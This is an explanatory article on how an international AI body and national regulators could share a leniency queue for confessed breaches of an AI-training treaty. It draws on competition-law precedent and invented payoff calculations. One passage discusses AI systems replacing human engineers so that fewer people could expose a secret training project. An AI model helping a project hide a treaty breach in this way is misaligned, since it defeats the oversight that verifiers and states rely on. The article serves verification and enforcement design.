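# Designing a confession queue shared by an international AI body and national regulators

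## What a confession queue is and why an AI agreement might need one

A confession queue is an enforcement authority's record of who admitted to a shared breach of the rules, and in what order. The first participant to come forward escapes punishment, and later ones get a smaller reduction or none. Competition authorities, the agencies that prosecute price-fixing, have run such queues for decades, and most of the vocabulary comes from them. *Leniency* means reduced punishment, or none, for a participant in a breach who reports it and helps the investigation. *Immunity* means full leniency, which authorities usually reserve for the first to report. The participant who reports is the *filer*, which can be a person, a company or a public body.

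Several groups have drafted agreements under which states would limit the training of powerful AI systems and an international body would verify compliance. Cheating would usually require several parties to act together in secret, and leniency for those who confess is designed for that situation.

### The race to confess

Leniency works by exploiting distrust among people who share a secret. In an imaginary cartel, three cement makers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, secretly agree to raise their prices. Each firm will earn another 40 million if the cartel survives. The fine is 100 million per firm, and investigators have a one-in-ten chance of uncovering the cartel without inside help. If the authority offers no leniency, no firm confesses, because confessing brings a certain fine of 100 million, which is the worst that can happen to a firm that keeps quiet.

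Now the authority promises immunity to the first firm that reports. Confessing would cost Alder no fine, only the profits it gives up. Silence is worth 30 million to Alder (the 40 million in profit, less an expected fine of 10 million) if the others also keep quiet, and minus 100 million if one of them reports. Let *q* be Alder's estimate of the probability that one of the others will report. Silence is then worth 30(1 − *q*) − 100*q*, or 30 − 130*q*, which drops below zero once *q* passes 3/13, about 23%. So Alder does better to confess even if it sees only a one-in-four chance that a partner will report. Birch can do the same calculation and knows that Alder is doing it, which raises every firm's *q*.

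The result depends on how the punishment compares with the gain from the cartel. If the cartel were worth 400 million to each firm and the fine stayed at 100 million, Alder would keep quiet until it thought betrayal was about 80% likely. Immunity is worth only as much as the punishment it removes. This will matter for AI, where the gain from a secret lead could far exceed any fine.

A confession queue also needs a way to record who came first. Alder's lawyers may learn of the cartel from a handful of emails and need weeks to collect the rest of the evidence. If they wait until the file is complete, Birch may get in ahead of them, but if they ring the authority at once, they have little to hand over. A *marker* solves this problem by giving the filer a time-stamped reservation of its place in the queue while it gathers evidence. Alder rings at 9.10 and receives a marker with a thirty-day deadline.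 Birch rings at 11.40 and gets second place. If Alder hands over the required evidence in time, it has *perfected* its marker, and its first place and the immunity that goes with it become final. If Alder misses the deadline, its place lapses and Birch moves up. How much evidence to require and how long to allow are separate design choices.

A filer differs from an innocent whistleblower in having taken part in the breach. Suppose a bookkeeper at Cedar finds the secret price lists and sends them to the authority. She needs protection from dismissal, and perhaps a reward, but she has done nothing that needs forgiving. Alder does need forgiveness, and gets it only in exchange for evidence. A person can also be both a whistleblower and a participant, like a bookkeeper who typed up false invoices for a year before sending them to the authority, or an engineer who wires up an undeclared cluster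 of AI chips on her manager's orders and later reports it.

### What people could confess under an AI agreement

Checking compliance with an AI agreement would be hard. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) define verification as any process that lets member states assess each other's compliance. They sort possible agreements into five families: states could transfer knowledge, transfer resources such as chips, pool resources, prepare for emergencies, or regulate AI under shared rules. Secret breaches, and so confessions, would arise mostly under agreements to regulate, though a state could also misuse chips that another state had sent it. They judge that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computation today, that five years of serious effort would probably make it possible, and that detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons would remain very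 hard to check even then. Satellites and intelligence services can show a rival the broad outline of a state's activity, such as its spending on chips and power, but they do not reliably show what the chips are computing.

Somebody inside the data centre does know. A confession queue gives that person, or their employer, a reason to speak up during the years before the verification hardware is ready. The queue would still be useful afterwards, because better inspection gives people a reason to confess sooner. In the cement example, raising the investigators' chance of success from one in ten to three in ten lowers the value of silence to Alder from 30 million to 10 million, so Alder confesses at a suspicion of 9% instead of 23%.

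*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest catalogue of what a signatory could do wrong. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods. The paper sets out a draft agreement that would halt progress towards such systems, possibly for decades. A confession queue does not depend on accepting that aim, because any agreement that limits training would need rules similar to the draft's.

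Under the draft, states would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to train a model. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the limit. States would report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance, and inspectors from the United States and China would have to approve each one in writing. Runs below 10²² FLOP would have no oversight. States would also keep any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) inside monitored facilities, and would forbid research that makes AI more capable or easier to train.

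*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related text that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds reporting requirements. Within 120 days, each state would submit a register of its large chip clusters, with locations, quantities and serial numbers, and would update it at least every 90 days. Each state would also announce any transfer of AI chips two weeks ahead.

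A party could breach these rules by failing to declare a training run, hiding chips or falsifying a register. The exact line between lawful and unlawful training is still undecided. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals since 2023, found suggested thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. A queue cannot open until that line is settled, because filers can confess only to something the rules clearly forbid.

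Breaches also differ in how many people must know about them. A hidden data centre needs a chip supplier, a builder and a power company as well as the laboratory that uses it, and any of them might file. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice projects that large. They worry more about small ones, in which a few researchers pursue a different approach to machine intelligence on common hardware. Such a group is hard for inspectors to find and also contains the fewest potential filers, which makes it harder for confessions to cover the gaps in inspection. Letting individual researchers file on their own account would help, because a team of four would then contain four possible filers instead of one.

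### Who could face punishment

Under Article IX of the draft agreement, each state would create or empower a domestic agency to penalise researchers and organisations for restricted research. Scher and colleagues concede that the penalties may need to be severe, and they cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which set fines and prison terms for unauthorised disclosure. In a footnote they suggest that states might extend the law on crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence. Severe penalties would deter violations and also make immunity worth seeking. If the fine were mild and the potential gain enormous, an AI laboratory would be like the cement maker who keeps quiet until betrayal is 80% likely.

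States could also face penalties for a breach. Under Article XI of the treaty text, the governing council could require extra monitoring, make a state give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, it could recommend "protective actions", which could extend to cyber sabotage and military attacks on AI hardware. The position of officials is less clear. A minister who signs a false register takes part in the breach just as the laboratory does, but if he signed on his government's orders, he has little to fear from that government's regulator.

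Different authorities control these punishments. A national prosecutor can spare a laboratory a fine but has no say over international sanctions. An international council could call off those sanctions but could not, on its own, stop a prosecutor. Article IX leaves penalties for laboratories to national agencies, so an international body that received a laboratory's confession could not itself pardon the laboratory.

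The drafts do not fill this gap elsewhere either. Scher and colleagues would require a state that discovers an oversized training run to report and halt it, and would have each domestic agency set up a secure channel for researchers who accidentally reach a forbidden result. Both drafts also protect whistleblowers from retaliation. None of these provisions reduces the punishment of a participant who comes forward, so none starts a race to confess.

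### The international bodies that people have proposed

In the MIRI draft agreement, the *international body* (the organisation that would verify compliance) is the Coalition Technical Body. A Director-General would run it for a four-year term, which the council could renew once. One division would track chips, another would check what the chips were doing, a third would monitor research, and an Information Consolidation division would collect reports from everyone else. Much of the body's information would come from member states, which would monitor each other with satellites and other intelligence tools and share what they found. The rest would come from declarations, interviews with researchers, auditors placed inside high-risk organisations, and individuals reporting through a secure channel, anonymously if they wished.

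Its strongest tool is the challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. A state could request one on credible information of dangerous AI activity, and the host would have 24 hours to open the site. Meanwhile, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. No state would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year unless the council changed the limit. The treaty text has the same deadline and limit but gives the power to a larger organisation, the International Superintelligence Agency, whose structure is based on that of the body that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention.

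| | Draft agreement (Scher and colleagues) | Treaty text (If Anyone Builds It) |
|---|---|---|
| Governing council | The United States and China at first; others may join | 15 states: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members |
| Approval of a challenge inspection | Consensus of the council | Majority of the council |
| Inspectors | A team acceptable to both the inspected and the requesting state | Agency officials acceptable to both the inspected and the requesting state |
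| Onward flow of information | Everything goes to the United States and China, unfiltered | No such rule in the article on information |

Two of these differences directly affect a confession. If a filer reported a breach that embarrassed the United States or China, the draft agreement's consensus rule would let that government block the inspection that could confirm it. In the council of 15, one state's vote could not block an inspection. The rule on information matters even more. The Coalition Technical Body could withhold nothing from the United States or China, so a laboratory that confessed to it would in effect be confessing to both governments.

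Other proposals would place the queue with a different body. Scholefield and colleagues describe several international laboratories that would build the most powerful models while everyone else stayed below a threshold. That threshold would be 10²⁴ FLOP under the Multinational AGI Consortium and 10²³ FLOP under the Joint AI Safety Laboratory. These laboratories are primarily developers, which makes them odd recipients for a rival's confession. The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend would instead rely on a network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, with authority to pause development when the risks were unacceptable. The national institutes would then have to share the international queue as a list, with no central office above them.

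### Why several authorities could claim the same breach

A *national authority* is a state's regulator or prosecutor with power to punish the breach. One breach can easily involve several of them. Scher and colleagues describe a company in one jurisdiction that hires an employee in another, who remotely operates chips in a third. They word their research ban broadly so that each of the three states remains responsible for prohibiting the activity within its jurisdiction. If each state has an agency that can impose penalties, the company faces three national authorities as well as the international body. A deal with one of them does not automatically settle the case with the others.

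Authorities can overlap within a single country too. In China, the Cyberspace Administration shares oversight of AI with the industry and science ministries, the National Development and Reform Commission and other agencies, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an autumn 2026 article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. In the United States, no federal law obliges AI developers to report safety incidents to the government, but some states have passed such laws. A laboratory with offices in both countries would struggle even to list the authorities it might confess to.

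No international body yet verifies compliance with an AI agreement, and Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their proposed agreement does not yet exist. According to Delo, the most concrete result of the September 2026 meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping was a channel between the two governments for reporting AI incidents. The White House accord that six technology companies signed the same month is a one-page document with no enforceable federal requirements, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*. In November, Trump declared the United States opposed to "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes verification mechanisms that vary in maturity and need further research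 and testing. Nobody appears to have published a design for a confession queue in this setting, so the nearest working models come from competition law and older treaties.

Anyone designing an international queue has to decide how it fits with the national ones. A marker from the international body could bind national authorities, so that a laboratory that files once keeps its place everywhere, or each authority could stay free to put another filer first. If one participant files with the international body on Monday and another files with a national regulator on Tuesday, the designer must decide whether the Monday filer comes first in both queues. The designer must also decide what happens when the regulator belongs to the *directing state*, the state that ordered, funded or knowingly sheltered the breach, because the filer would then be confessing to a government that was involved.

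## What happens when authorities keep separate queues

In the European Union, both the European Commission, the EU's executive, and each member state's competition authority can prosecute a cartel that restricts trade between member states. Once the Commission opens proceedings, the national authorities lose the power to act on the same case. Until then, a cartel member has to consider every authority, because each keeps its own queue for confessions. The freight company DHL was fined in Italy partly because the queues were separate.

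### How DHL went from first place to third

On 5 June 2007, DHL applied to the Commission, ahead of its competitors, for immunity over several cartels among international freight forwarders, which arrange the shipping of other companies' goods. The dispute that followed went to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, as DHL Express (case C-428/14). *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber) of 20 January 2016* (2016) sets out the dates.

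On 12 July, DHL also sent the Italian competition authority a summary application, a short filing that keeps an applicant's place with a national authority while another authority examines the full case. The filing described unlawful conduct in international freight forwarding but gave no specific example from road transport. DHL later explained that it had not yet found any. The Italian officials took the filing to cover only air and sea freight.

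On 24 September, the Commission granted DHL conditional immunity for air, sea and road together. Deutsche Bahn, the German rail group that owned the rival forwarder Schenker, applied to the Commission over sea freight on 5 November and over road freight on 19 November. On 12 December, Schenker sent the Italian authority a summary application about road freight in Italy. Eight days later, DHL gave the Commission information about road forwarders in Italy but did not extend its Italian filing. A third forwarder, Agility, filed in Italy over road freight on 12 May 2008.

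In June 2008, the Commission decided to pursue only the air freight cartel and left sea and road to the national authorities. DHL extended its Italian filing to road freight on 23 June, saying this only supplemented its July 2007 filing, but the Italian authority disagreed. On 15 June 2011, the authority found that DHL, Schenker, Agility and others had run a cartel in road freight to and from Italy. Schenker paid no fine because it was the first to report. The authority fined DHL and Agility but cut their fines to about half the initial amounts.

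| Order of filing on road freight | European Commission | Italian authority |
|---|---|---|
| First | DHL, 5 June 2007 | Schenker, 12 December 2007 |
| Second | Schenker, 19 November 2007 | Agility, 12 May 2008 |
| Third | Agility, 20 November 2007 | DHL, 23 June 2008 |

DHL lost its place because its July 2007 filing in Italy did not expressly mention road freight. It had reached the Italian authority five months before Schenker, so one clear sentence about road transport would probably have kept it ahead. The Commission's decision to drop road freight made the Italian queue matter but did not change its order.

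DHL appealed, arguing that the Italian authority should have read its short filing in light of the full one in Brussels, which covered road freight. A regional court rejected the appeal, and Italy's Council of State, the next court up, asked the Court of Justice for guidance. The Court held that the two applications had no legal link, even where both described the same conduct. EU law had no common rules on leniency, so Italian law governed a filing made in Italy. The Commission and the national authorities had agreed on a model leniency programme through their cooperation network, but the network could not make binding rules.

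The judges also decided that the Italian authority was allowed to contact DHL or the Commission about the gap but did not have to. A duty to ask would weaken the filer's own duty to cooperate and place one application above another in a system that treats them as equals. Filers therefore had to make the scope of each application clear themselves.

There is a good argument for that rule. If a vague note in one country could rely on the details in a fuller filing elsewhere, a company could send vague notes everywhere and add the details once it saw who else had come forward. But the rule is equally hard on honest early filers, who rarely know everything yet. Markers exist for that reason. Wolters Kluwer's *DHL Italy*, a commentary for practising lawyers, recommends filing in every relevant jurisdiction and describing the same conduct each time, which helps only if the company already knows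 what the conduct was.

An AI laboratory could fall into the same gap. Suppose an imaginary laboratory, Larch, discovers that its staff carried out an undeclared training run. It files with the international body and sends a short note about the run to each national authority concerned. Three months later, it learns that the chips used for the run were also missing from one country's register. By then, the chip supplier has told that country's regulator about the false register. If the international body pursues only the training run, Larch gets immunity for the run but a fine for the register, even though it was the first to expose the scheme.

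### The harms that businesses and officials describe

The Business and Industry Advisory Committee (BIAC) represents companies at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members are mostly wealthy states. Its paper *Use of Markers in Leniency Programs*, written before a December 2014 meeting of competition officials, lists the problems that separate queues cause. First on the list is that different companies can be first in line in different countries. BIAC wrote that this happens because an early filer often does not know how far the cartel reached, particularly in smaller markets, and so leaves some countries out.

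A split result can make companies less willing to cooperate. A company that is first in one country has to admit everything there. In a country where it came second, the same admissions can increase its punishment, and some authorities offer leniency only to the first filer. Customers may also sue it for damages. The company therefore has a reason to play down in one country what it has confessed in another. The company that beat it in the second country has the same reason, so investigators end up with at least two witnesses who are reluctant to cooperate fully. The OECD's *Use of Markers in Leniency Programmes* (2014), a staff background paper, raises the same difficulty: "How can a company rebut in one jurisdiction what it has confessed in another?"

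Some confessions have led to action elsewhere. *The future of leniency programmes* (Lapenta, 2023) describes cases in Latin America. After leniency filings and an exchange of information among Chile, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru, the authorities opened several investigations into members of the same cartel. The secretariat of the Andean Community, a regional bloc, later imposed a fine using information that Ecuador had obtained from a leniency applicant and passed on.

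The MIRI draft agreement would make this routine, because it would require the Coalition Technical Body to share everything with the United States and China. If the two countries' authorities kept separate queues, Larch would have a place in each one only if it had also filed there.

BIAC's warning about leaks concerns the weeks before anyone files. A company needs a local lawyer in each country where it wants leniency. Before taking the work, the lawyer has to check that the firm does not already represent another member of the cartel, which means learning the names of all the members. Small countries have few firms with an international reputation in competition law, and those firms often already act for another member, so the company may have to approach several before it finds one that is free. With each conversation, more people learn which product and which companies are involved, and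 a leak before the raids could badly damage the investigation. Very few lawyers would probably understand an AI agreement at first, and the big laboratories might already be clients of most of them.

A single marker valid everywhere would require fewer of these conversations, but it could also cause leaks. According to the OECD's *Summary of Discussion of the Roundtable on the Use of Markers* (2015), the EU's delegates objected that the receiving authority would first have to ask all the others whether immunity was still available.

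The OECD paper also describes how a single authority can deter a company from filing anywhere. If one country's marker rules are onerous or unclear, a company cannot count on immunity there. If that country also imposes heavy penalties, the company may decide to stay silent everywhere. Filing in several countries is also harder because offices open at different hours, work in different languages and set different deadlines. In 2014 the time for completing a marker ranged from two weeks in Japan and Sweden to 90 days in Chile. Some companies respond by filing hastily, with thin evidence, or by filing in countries where they are not sure that the cartel operated.

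Even a company that is first in every queue can find it hard to predict what each authority will demand. Wesseling (2015), in *Confession Consequences in a Crowded Investigative Environment*, points out that leniency requires "full cooperation" and that each authority decides what this means as the case goes on. The risk of excessive demands grows when many authorities use that discretion at once.

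Not all competition officials at the 2014 meeting saw a single queue as the goal. The chair, William Baer, questioned whether every affected country needs to act to deter a cartel. Separate queues can also attract more applicants. In its DHL ruling, the Court of Justice noted that a company too late for immunity at the Commission might still be the first to tell a national authority, and could win full immunity there if the Commission did not pursue the matter. The judges thought this suited the purpose of leniency, which is to encourage applications rather than limit their number. With a single queue, that company would have less reason to come forward.

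### Do separate queues stop people confessing?

The complaints above come largely from companies and their lawyers, who would benefit from a simpler system. DHL's experience shows that separate queues can hurt a company that files. A designer also needs to know how many cartel members decided not to confess because they would have had to file with several authorities.

In a 2014 background paper, OECD staff found insufficient evidence that a shared marker would bring in filings that authorities were otherwise missing, and they described the analysis of companies' incentives as largely speculative. The OECD's *Executive Summary of the Discussion on the Use of Markers* (2015) repeated that there was not enough evidence that the complexity of several regimes affected the incentive to apply. The background paper did make one argument for a shared marker despite the uncertainty. Cartels do so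 much damage that exposing one extra average-sized cartel for every hundred might save tens of millions of dollars a year, which is more than a medium-sized competition authority spends. The staff acknowledged that this calculation was stylised.

The poll that BIAC cited is suggestive at best. At a 2013 conference, none of 150 experienced cartel lawyers had worked on a case with more than ten leniency applications, although more than 50 jurisdictions could prosecute cartels. BIAC concluded that companies file only where they fear punishment. This is bad for the authorities they skip, but it also shows that a company can confess without joining dozens of the queues.

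Lapenta reports that leniency applications fell by 58% in OECD jurisdictions between 2015 and 2021, and by 65% across all 51 jurisdictions with complete data. The Covid-19 pandemic cannot explain all of the drop, because the average number of applications was already 42% lower in 2019 than in 2015. Lapenta lists several possible causes, including damages claims, the risk of criminal charges, generous settlements for companies that wait, and the danger of not being first in every jurisdiction. He does not think any of them could explain the drop alone.

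Views differ on how much separate queues have contributed to the decline in applications, and most of the evidence is opinion. In 2023, BIAC listed the cost of filing in many jurisdictions and inconsistency between programmes among the likely reasons. The law firm Allen & Overy blamed costs and uncertainty, including exposure to liability in other countries. Surveys are slightly closer to measurement. Lapenta cites one from 2019–20 in which 17% of practitioners and 13% of regulators thought heavy administrative and cooperation requirements were the main reason for the decline in immunity applications. Those requirements include collecting old documents and interviewing former staff, which a company would have to do even with a single queue, so the share who would blame separate queues in particular is probably smaller.

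The figures do not point clearly to separate queues either. At least 44 jurisdictions adopted leniency programmes between 1999 and 2011, so companies faced many queues well before 2015. Filings have also recovered quickly in some places. Allen & Overy reports that the Commission received twice as many applications in 2022 as in 2021. South Africa had fewer than ten a year for five years and then 21 in 2021/22, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Leniency is in decline… isn’t it?*. The number of separate queues changes too slowly to cause swings like these.

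Norton Rose Fulbright also suggests that there have been few global cartel cases in recent years. One global cartel can produce applications in many countries, so if ten authorities would each have received a filing about it, its absence lowers the total by ten. The total also falls if companies keep confessing but file in fewer places.

A better test would compare filings about cartels that operated in one country with filings about cartels that crossed borders. If separate queues deter confessions, filings about cross-border cartels should have fallen further. Lapenta's regional totals do not separate the two kinds of cartel. Even this comparison would miss the cartels that nobody reported, which are the ones a designer most wants to count.

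### Five authorities and one laboratory

This calculation uses invented numbers to show when separate queues should matter. Larch now faces five national authorities that can each punish the same breach. It has an 80% chance of being first to confess at each, and pays 50 million wherever it comes second.

Suppose first that the five races are independent, so the result of one doesn't help predict the others. Larch then has a 0.8⁵, or about 33%, chance of being first in all five. With one shared queue, a single race settles all five cases, and the chance of full immunity is 80%.

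Larch's expected fine is 50 million in both systems. With independent queues, each of the five authorities has a 20% chance of fining Larch 50 million, which gives an expected fine of 10 million per authority. With a shared queue, Larch has a 20% chance of losing everywhere and paying 250 million.

| Larch's result | Five independent queues | One shared queue |
|---|---|---|
| No fine | 33% | 80% |
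| One fine (50 million) | 41% | 0% |
| Two to four fines (100–200 million) | 26% | 0% |
| Five fines (250 million) | 0.03% | 20% |
| Expected total fine | 50 million | 50 million |

A company that cares only about the average fine has no reason to prefer either system. But a company that could survive a fine of 100 million and would go bankrupt at 150 million should prefer the separate queues, where its risk of bankruptcy is 6% instead of 20%.

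The shared queue has the advantage when a single prosecution causes most of the damage. One conviction might put Larch's managers in prison or lose the company its licence, and four more would add little. Let *D* be this extra loss, in millions, which Larch suffers once if any authority prosecutes it. The expected cost of confessing is then 50 + 0.67*D* with independent queues and 50 + 0.2*D* with a shared one.

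Suppose that keeping quiet has an expected cost of 120 million under either system. Larch will confess to independent queues only if *D* is below about 104 million, but will confess to a shared queue as long as *D* is below 350 million. Between those two figures, the authorities get a confession only if they share a queue.

The severe penalties that Scher and colleagues think an AI agreement may need would raise *D*. A higher *D* strengthens the case for a shared queue until even a 20% risk of prosecution is too much for a filer to accept.

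If Larch has one rival, independent queues give that rival a 67% chance of being first at at least one of the five authorities, compared with 20% under a shared queue. Separate queues therefore give the rival more reason to file as well, which could bring investigators a second witness. They could also make Larch more worried about staying silent, an effect that the fixed figure of 120 million doesn't include.

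Real races are seldom independent. If Larch's lawyers contact all five authorities on the same morning, a rival that filed the day before is probably ahead at all of them, and one that files the day after is behind at all of them. If one event settles all five races with probability *c*, and the races are otherwise independent, Larch's chance of full immunity is 0.8*c* + 0.33(1 − *c*). This is 56% when *c* is 0.5 and 75% when *c* is 0.9, only five percentage points below its chance in the shared queue. The expected fine is 50 million whatever the value of *c*, because the average does not depend on whether Larch loses the races together or separately.

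The more closely the queues move together, the less there is to gain from merging them. This may be one reason evidence of lost filings is hard to find in competition law, where members of international cartels often seek markers in both the United States and the EU. A company with good lawyers in both places can get much of the benefit of a shared queue by filing in both at once.

A firm's place can also differ from queue to queue. Suppose that Larch has five partners in five countries, and that each time one of them, equally likely to be any of the five, reaches its home regulator before Larch does. Larch still has an 80% chance of being first at each authority and an expected fine of 50 million, but it never wins full immunity.

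An AI breach could easily produce races like that. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company, a remote employee and chips, each in a different country. The company knows what model it was training, the employee knows how the work was hidden, and whoever hosts the chips knows where they are. Each would probably confess first to the regulator at home, and each confession would cover only part of the breach.

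## Decide who may file, for which breaches and on how much evidence

The company, the remote employee and the chip host in the last example could each confess to part of the same breach. Before setting any deadline, a designer has to decide which of them may hold a place in the queue and which breaches a confession can cover.

### Who may hold a place

A laboratory is usually the most valuable filer because it controls the records. But a director might call the authority without the board's backing, and the board might later disown him. *Criminal Enforcement*, the chapter on cartel cases in the US Justice Department's manual for prosecutors, requires a company's confession to be "truly a corporate act" rather than separate admissions by directors or staff. An AI queue needs a similar rule, because a corporate filing commits the whole organisation to search its logs and make its engineers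 available.

Other people may know things that the laboratory's board does not know or would rather not report. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, lists the people who would have information about each kind of violation.

| Breach | People likely to know |
|---|---|
| False declaration about a known training run | Researchers and engineers on the run, the executives or officials who ordered it, and anyone who deceived the monitoring equipment |
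| Secret use of a declared chip cluster | The same people, plus the staff who manage the cluster |
| Hidden cluster | All of these, plus builders, maintenance and security staff, suppliers of chips and power, and finance and legal staff |

The table supports letting suppliers and officials file as well as staff. A chip dealer who knowingly shipped undeclared processors took part in the breach and needs forgiveness, whereas a power company that sold the electricity in good faith can send a tip. An official who signed a false register may be the only person able to prove who asked for it, though his position is harder if he acted on his government's orders.

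Former staff should be able to file in their own names, including an engineer who helped Larch hide a run and now works for a competitor. When a US company qualifies for the strongest form of leniency, prosecutors promise not to charge its current directors, officers and employees if they cooperate, but that promise does not automatically cover people who have left.

### How many people could file

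Letting individuals file helps most when many people know about a breach. Baker and colleagues counted the names in the published credits of three models from 2023 and 2024. They found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4 (excluding the Microsoft staff who supplied its computing), 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. The companies define "contributor" differently, and the lists probably leave out many people who could report a breach, such as data-centre builders.

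The chance that someone reports a breach depends heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose each of them has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, an invented figure, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* people reports is then 1 − 0.995ⁿ. That is 76% for 287 people, 35% for the 85 whom OpenAI called core contributors, and 6% for a team of 12. The cement maker Alder preferred to confess once it thought betrayal was more than 23% likely. A laboratory with Alder's payoffs would reach that point when 53 people knew, or 263 if each person's chance of reporting were only 0.1%.

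A careful violator would try to reduce both numbers. Baker and colleagues warn that it could confine the work to a small, vetted group under surveillance. People under surveillance are also less likely to act independently, so the formula would overstate the risk of a leak. They therefore call the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear, though these are simple and could start sooner than monitoring hardware.

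As countermeasures, they suggest requiring a laboratory to send relevant staff, at regular intervals, to a nearby building that the verifier secures. Every visit would last the same time, so that nobody could identify an informant by the length of their stay. Staff could also check the parts of their employer's declarations that relate to their own work. An engineer who has never heard of a secret run may still notice that the declared chip use is wrong. Sending every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC or Amazon's cloud business would be impractical, because each has around 100,000 people.

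A violator trying to defeat the monitoring equipment at the hardware level would probably need specialists in hardware security, which could increase the number of people who know about the violation. One academic interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 such specialists, including graduate students, and another estimated that Europe has at least 200. A verifier might be able to offer most of the leading specialists a chance to report.

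Automation could make a report less likely. Baker and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that AI systems could reduce the number of people a large project needs, and so the number who could expose it. They add that a project could still need human leaders and data-centre staff even if AI did all the engineering. If automation cut a group of 287 to 30, the chance of a report in the example above would fall from 76% to 14%.

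Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of requiring developers to train automated engineers to refuse to help with violations and try to report them. People could remove that training, but those people would then become potential informants themselves. In a confession queue, a report from an AI system should count as a tip, since the system has no punishment to escape. It could still matter to the laboratory, as a human employee's tip does.

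### When employees race their employer

In July 2025, the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division and the US Postal Service began offering rewards to people who report cartels. On 29 January 2026 they announced the first, a $1 million payment to a person whose information had led to a $3.28 million criminal penalty for EBlock, an online auction platform for used cars. EBlock had bought a company whose staff were rigging bids with outsiders and placing fake bids, and it did not act immediately to stop them. EBlock cooperated when the government approached it, but the insider had already reported.

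According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, a reward requires information that is new to the government and leads to a criminal fine, or an equivalent recovery, of at least $1 million. The reward is normally 15% to 30% of that sum. People who led or started the scheme, or coerced others into it, get nothing. Lesser participants can qualify, though their role may affect the amount.

Leniency appeals mainly to people who fear punishment, while rewards also appeal to the junior engineer whom no prosecutor would bother to charge. US law already let a guilty employee seek leniency without the company, and *Requirements of the Individual Leniency Program*, a chapter from an antitrust handbook, describes the resulting friction between a company and its culpable employees as intentional. The rewards add a financial motive to that conflict.

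Early signs suggest that people are responding. Omeed Assefi, a senior official in the division, spoke of a "frenzy" of people coming forward and a "massive effect on case generation", according to Mondaq's *DOJ's First Antitrust Whistleblower Payout Signals A New Enforcement Playbook*. But he was describing his own programme, and his account rests on one announced payment. The OECD's staff noted in 2014 that information from whistleblowers and informants is often outdated or biased, so a rise in tips could overstate the rise in useful cases.

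An employee's filing should weaken the laboratory's claim to immunity without destroying it. Suppose an engineer at Larch reports an undeclared training run on Monday, and Larch's lawyers call to confess on Thursday. If Larch lost its place in the queue entirely because of her filing, it would have little reason to hand over the training logs, which she could not lawfully copy. If her filing had no effect, Larch could ignore the risk from its own staff and wait to confess until another company seemed likely to.

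US policy takes a middle course. The Justice Department gives a company "Type A" leniency only if nobody else has already told it about the cartel. If an employee has already reported it, the company can still apply for "Type B" leniency, provided prosecutors do not yet have enough evidence to convict it and leniency would not be unfair to others. Type A automatically protects the company's current directors and staff, but under Type B prosecutors decide whether to prosecute them.

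An AI queue could copy this by keeping one list for organisations and another for individuals. Larch's engineer would be first on the individual list, and Larch could still be first among organisations, ahead of its chip supplier. But Larch's executives would no longer be sure of escaping punishment. They decide when the company files, so the people responsible for a delay would bear its consequences. Separate lists would work less well for a team of four researchers, where the organisation and the individuals are almost the same, and a single list would be simpler.

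The US reward formula transfers less easily. A percentage of the fine is worth little if the violator is a state laboratory that will never pay one, or if an engineer owns shares in her employer worth more than any likely reward. A fixed payment when inspectors confirm the breach would avoid the first problem. The Justice Department (2026) took a small step in this direction on 20 October, when it announced a separate fraud programme that pays an up-front award for tips leading to criminal charges. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only for allegations that the verifier can confirm independently, to discourage false ones. They also list asylum as a possible incentive, which could matter more than money to an engineer in a hostile state.

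Once a US company has applied for leniency, employees who must report information as part of its application cannot claim a reward for that information. An AI queue should keep that limit, or staff would have a reason to withhold evidence from their employer's internal investigation and report it for a reward. But the limit also lets a laboratory block its own staff from rewards by filing a vague marker, so the marker should lapse quickly if the evidence does not follow.

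### Which breaches qualify

US leniency for cartels covers price-fixing, bid-rigging and agreements to divide markets. An AI queue needs an equally definite list, taken from the agreement: an undeclared or oversized training run, a hidden cluster, a false chip register, and interference with monitoring equipment. Thresholds will probably change as training becomes more efficient, so the rules should also specify which version applies. They could follow the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, which, according to its *Leniency Policy* page, judges each application under the policy in force when the applicant received its marker.

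The designer must then decide how much of a scheme one marker covers. JD Supra reports that the Antitrust Division tailors a marker's scope to the facts the applicant gives when requesting it. That suits a cartel in one product. For AI, the marker should cover the training run the filer names, the chips used in that run and any declaration that concealed it. Larch would then keep its place in the queue for the false register it discovered three months later, as long as the register hid the same run. It would need a new marker for an unrelated cluster.

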